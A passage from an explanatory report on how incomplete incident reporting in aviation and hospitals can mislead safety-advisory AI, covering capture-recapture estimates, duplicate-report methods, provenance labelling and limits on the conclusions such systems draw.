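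The radar counts also do not show whether a pilot had the other aircraft in sight and had agreed to stay clear of it. This practice, called visual separation, was routine at the airport, so many of the 15,214 encounters may have been ordinary traffic. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) notes that the NTSB first received estimates that conflicted with later ones, and that there was no standard definition of a close encounter.

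Recorded data can also be falsely reassuring. Near Reagan National Airport, cockpit collision-avoidance systems issued instructions to climb, descend or level off 13.9 times per 10,000 flights, compared with a national average of 21.7. An advisory AI that ranked airports by this rate would have rated Reagan National safer than average. But the systems do not issue these instructions below 900 feet, and the collision there happened at 278 feet.

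Other radar data gave more direct evidence of the danger. On the stretch of helicopter route where the collision happened, 260 of 523 flights went above the altitude limit at least once. Even a helicopter that kept to the limit could pass only about 75 feet below a plane approaching Runway 33, where Flight 5342 was due to land.

Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, explains that before the accident the FAA had radar data but had not used it to track close encounters. The airline could not see that data, and the Army did not collect safety data from its helicopter flights. An automated FAA system flagged 874 potentially risky encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, but FAA reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision. The reviewers focused on whether anyone had broken the rules and did not normally look for pilots'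 voluntary reports. A model trained on their decisions would have learned that none of the 874 encounters was a near midair collision.

After a helicopter and a passenger jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, local controllers proposed moving or removing that part of the route. They also asked the FAA to mark danger spots on the helicopter chart. The FAA did neither, and said that "hotspots" were for movements on the ground. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the FAA's failure to review the available data and act on recommendations as part of the probable cause.

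The NTSB has recommended that the FAA define a close encounter objectively, publish a database of them, and promptly tell everyone involved. There is some evidence that telling people helps. One helicopter operator changed its procedures after learning that its aircraft had set off collision alerts on airliners.

### Estimating the events that nobody found

Biologists can estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Capture–recapture applies the same reasoning to two lists of events. Suppose hospital staff report 200 harmful events, a review of the same patients' records finds 300, and 60 events are on both lists. The review found 60 of the 200 reported events, or 30%. If it also found 30% of the unreported events, then its 300 events are 30% of the total, which is

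200 × 300 / 60 = 1,000 events

The two lists contain 440 different events between them, so an estimated 560 are on neither. The reporting rate is 200 in 1,000, or 20%. Allowing only for chance, the 95% confidence interval for the total is about 800 to 1,200.

The estimate is too low when the same events tend to reach both lists. A patient's fall is easy for staff to notice and easy for a reviewer to find in the notes, while a slow build-up of fluid may escape both. Suppose 1,000 events really happened, and 200 of them were obvious:

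| | Obvious events | Subtle events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events that happened | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Reported by staff | 120 (60%) | 80 (10%) | 200 |
| Found by the review | 140 (70%) | 160 (20%) | 300 |
| On both lists | 84 | 16 | 100 |

The formula now gives 200 × 300 / 100 = 600 events, so the hospital's corrected estimate is still 400 short of the true total of 1,000. Calculating each group separately gives the right answers (120 × 140 / 84 = 200 and 80 × 160 / 16 = 800). A hospital could do this for falls and fluid overload, but it cannot sort events by every feature that makes them easy to notice. An event that no one noticed and that left no trace in the records cannot appear on either list.

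Other mistakes make the estimate too high. If 60 of the review's 300 events were false alarms, the correct estimate would be 200 × 240 / 60 = 800. If the hospital failed to recognise 20 of the 60 matches, the estimate would rise to 1,500. Matching can be difficult. *A pathway from fragmentation to interoperability through standards-based enterprise architecture* (Wong, Gong and Ushiro, 2025) points out that hospitals have no common data structure for safety events. The NTSB could not rule out that reports in different systems described the same close calls near Washington. ASRS makes matching harder by removing identifying details.

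Hospitals can at least collect the two lists. Pierdevara, Porcel-Gálvez and Eiras (2025), in *Adverse events identified by a trigger tool as indicators of patient safety*, combined record review with voluntary reports in a Portuguese internal medicine department. A sensible next step would be to give advisory AI the estimated totals instead of the raw counts, but this is only a proposal so far.

### Estimating reporting rates from duplicate reports

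A city parks department knows when someone first complained about a fallen tree, but usually not when the tree fell. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, found a way to estimate the delay from duplicate complaints. The first report establishes that the problem exists. Any further reports before the city inspects it show how quickly people report a problem of that kind:

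reporting rate = number of later reports / total time observed after the first report

Suppose ten fallen trees each lie in the street for five days after their first report, and people file 20 more reports about them in total. That is 20 reports over 50 tree-days, or 0.4 reports per tree per day, so a fallen tree waits an average of 1/0.4 = 2.5 days for its first report. The "reporting rate" here is the number of reports per tree per day, not the share of events that people report.

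Liu and colleagues estimated that people in New York typically took 2.2 days to first report a hazardous tree in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For problems with roots, sewers and pavements, the delays were 111 and 221 days. People reported faster in areas with higher incomes and a larger share of white residents. The researchers checked their method using storms, because they knew roughly when the damage had happened. The parks department was considering using the estimates to inspect more often in areas where people report slowly.

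Liu and colleagues' method requires people to report independently and the agency to log every duplicate. They say it suits public problems but not private ones such as food poisoning, where the people affected are likely to talk to each other. It could suit lasting airport hazards, such as the painted concrete at Los Angeles that a pilot reported to ASRS, because many crews pass them. It would not suit a drug error that two nurses saw and discussed. To use the method, ASRS would also need to keep the date of each report when its analysts combine several into one, and to allow for the effect of its own warnings on later reports.

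*Artificial intelligence in healthcare* describes a statistical model for finding underreporting in clinical trials. The model uses patient data to estimate how often each trial site reports adverse events, and flags sites whose reporting looks abnormal. De Micco and colleagues report that another model had an AUROC of 0.92 in a test on simulated underreporting. A site with few reports might have healthier patients, so a flag is a reason to audit the site but does not prove that staff are hiding anything.

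### Protecting the record from AI's mistakes

Better estimates of missing events will not stop AI from adding errors to the reports that people do file. Four precautions could limit this.

| Precaution | What it needs | What it fixes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance labels | Software that marks who or what wrote each part | Developers can leave AI-written material out of training | Text from a private chatbot, and people's own mistakes |
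| Keeping the reporter's original words | Secure storage for the first version, without names | People can check or redo later labels | Whatever the reporter left out or slanted |
| A new human-labelled sample every year | Staff time and a random choice of reports | The hospital can measure how far AI has moved the labels | Bias in the staff's own judgement |
| Showing AI suggestions only after the analyst has decided | A form that saves the analyst's first answer | The suggestion cannot influence that answer | Slower work, and the analyst's own errors |

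Related experiments support parts of these proposed precautions, but no published study appears to have tracked any of them in a live incident database over several years.

An "AI generated" mark, like the one on the summary in OECD's *AI Language Models Fail at Early Clinical Reasoning, Raising Patient Safety Concerns* (2026), is useful, but a better label would distinguish text that AI wrote alone, AI text that a person edited, and AI suggestions that a person accepted unchanged. Software should add the label automatically, because when the Singapore hospital asked supervisors to log their use of an AI tool, the log was incomplete.

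The NTSB's Washington report shows how disclosure can help readers. It states that an FAA AI model produced one summary of the close-call reports, and it separately lists the themes NTSB staff found in 13 ASRS reports. Both mention Runway 33 and poor communication. Only the staff's list includes helicopters flying too high and one controller handling both helicopters and planes, which the NTSB counts among the causes of the collision. This does not prove that the model missed anything, since the two summaries may cover different reports, but readers know to check because the NTSB disclosed the model's role.

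Original narratives are valuable because later readers can start from them instead of from an AI's conclusion. In the supply-chain experiment described earlier, the auditor did far better with the underlying documents than with the AI agents' reports when the agents had missed the true fault. If AI helps draft the narrative, the hospital should also keep what the reporter first typed or dictated.

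A small human-labelled sample can reveal a serious problem. In the label-loop example, 91% of reports were eventually labelled "individual error", whereas unaided staff would have chosen that label for 60%. If staff labelled a random 200 reports without AI, they would estimate the unaided share to within about 7 percentage points, so a gap of 31 points would be obvious. Detecting the first year's drift, from 60% to 67%, would take about 1,000 reports, which would narrow the margin to 3 points. Rare hazards need a separate search, because a random sample of 200 has an 82% chance of missing a hazard that appears in 1 in 1,000 reports.

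The hospital could also use the sample to correct its totals. Suppose 81% of all its reports have the label "individual error". In the sample, the AI-assisted process gives that label to 80% of reports, while unaided staff give it to 60%. Subtracting the 20-point difference gives a corrected total of 61%. The hospital needs a new sample every year because the model and the staff's judgement can change.

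The reviewers who looked for skin reactions were faster and more accurate with AI help, and a hospital might not want to lose that benefit by delaying every suggestion. It could instead hide the suggestion for a random tenth of reports. In the Swedish region that receives about 13,000 reports a year, this would produce about 1,300 reports labelled without AI help, enough for the 3-point margin. Comparing their labels with those on the other reports would also show how much the suggestions change people's answers.

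### Limiting what the model may conclude

Advisory AI will have to work with incomplete data for the foreseeable future, so developers should limit the conclusions it can draw.

A safety-advisory AI should cite the reports behind each answer. Ordinary software can then check that every quotation appears word for word in the cited report, a check that would have caught many of the quotations invented by the small model that Nanyonga and colleagues tested. A person still has to judge whether a genuine quotation supports the advice. Readers also cannot tell from the citations alone whether the cited reports are unrepresentative.

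The model should also not estimate how common a hazard is, or which of two hazards is more common, unless it has suitable data. It can give the number of reports, which is usually a minimum for the number of events. To calculate a rate, it also needs the number of flights or patients and a credible estimate of the share of events that people report. Developers could enforce this with code, much as SAFE-AI uses code to check doses, instead of relying on the model to follow a warning.

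Finally, the AI should tell users which groups and events the reports cover poorly. The developer has to find this out from other sources, because the reports alone cannot show it. Suppose the staff on a ward ask what they should worry about most. The AI might reply that it found 50 reports of falls and 2 of fluid overload, but that a review of patients' records showed that staff reported most falls and almost no cases of fluid overload. It could explain that the reports therefore cannot be used to rank the two dangers, then describe how the falls happened and suggest precautions.

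Coverage of AI incidents is thin almost everywhere. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends combining mandatory, voluntary and public reporting, with an independent agency to investigate major incidents. It also suggests exploring ways to collect technical data automatically, which might eventually give AI something like a flight recorder. CSET warns that inconsistent data may be inadequate for statistics, so an advisory AI that uses today's databases should be especially reluctant to give rates.

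These limits do not justify inaction. The pilots' 18 reports a year could not show how often planes and helicopters came dangerously close near Washington, but they were more than enough reason to check the radar data. When advisory AI declines to estimate a frequency, it should suggest where to find a better answer. It is still unclear whether busy users would follow that suggestion, but researchers could test this fairly easily.

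### Could more reports outweigh the distortions?

A hospital safety manager might object that these precautions protect a record that already misses about half of patient harm. If AI finds more of that harm or makes it easier to report, some badly chosen labels could be acceptable. Tejal Gandhi, an executive at the healthcare company Press Ganey, makes a similar case in Fierce Healthcare's *Our patients deserve better safety reporting. AI could be the answer*. Gandhi says that searching reports for words such as "wheelchair" revealed overlooked dangers to patients with disabilities, but the article gives no measured results. InPhase's 200% increase in near-miss reports is a target, not a measured result.

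If a company achieved such an increase, the benefit could be large. In the earlier example of a rare hazard that causes 10 events, tripling the reporting rate from 5% to 15% would cut the chance of having no reports from about 60% to about 20%.

However, more reports do not necessarily make comparisons fairer. In the earlier example of two equally common hazards with reporting rates of 40% and 5%, doubling both rates would leave the first looking eight times as common. If an easier form mainly helps staff report events they already notice, the first rate might rise to 80% while the second stays at 5%, making the first hazard look 16 times as common. A tool that searches medical records could reduce this distortion by finding events that staff overlook. Hospitals should therefore ask vendors which events their product adds, as well as how many.

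The results measured so far are about finding events, such as the 34 unreported incidents in nearly 300,000 notes and the adrenaline overdoses in ambulance charts. They do not show that a hospital's staff reported more or that fewer patients came to harm. The manager's objection is still largely right about discovering hazards, because people can relabel a report later if they have the original narrative, but they cannot learn from an event that nobody recorded. When the AI is used to rank hazards or track trends, however, extra reports could make its advice worse unless the hospital also measures its reporting rates.

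A hospital could test this by giving an AI reporting tool to randomly chosen wards. Reviewers who did not know which wards had the tool would look for harmful events in a random sample of patient records from every ward, covering periods before and after the tool was introduced, and calculate what share of those events staff had reported. If that share rose more on the wards with the tool, staff there would be reporting more of the harm that occurs, whether or not harm had increased.
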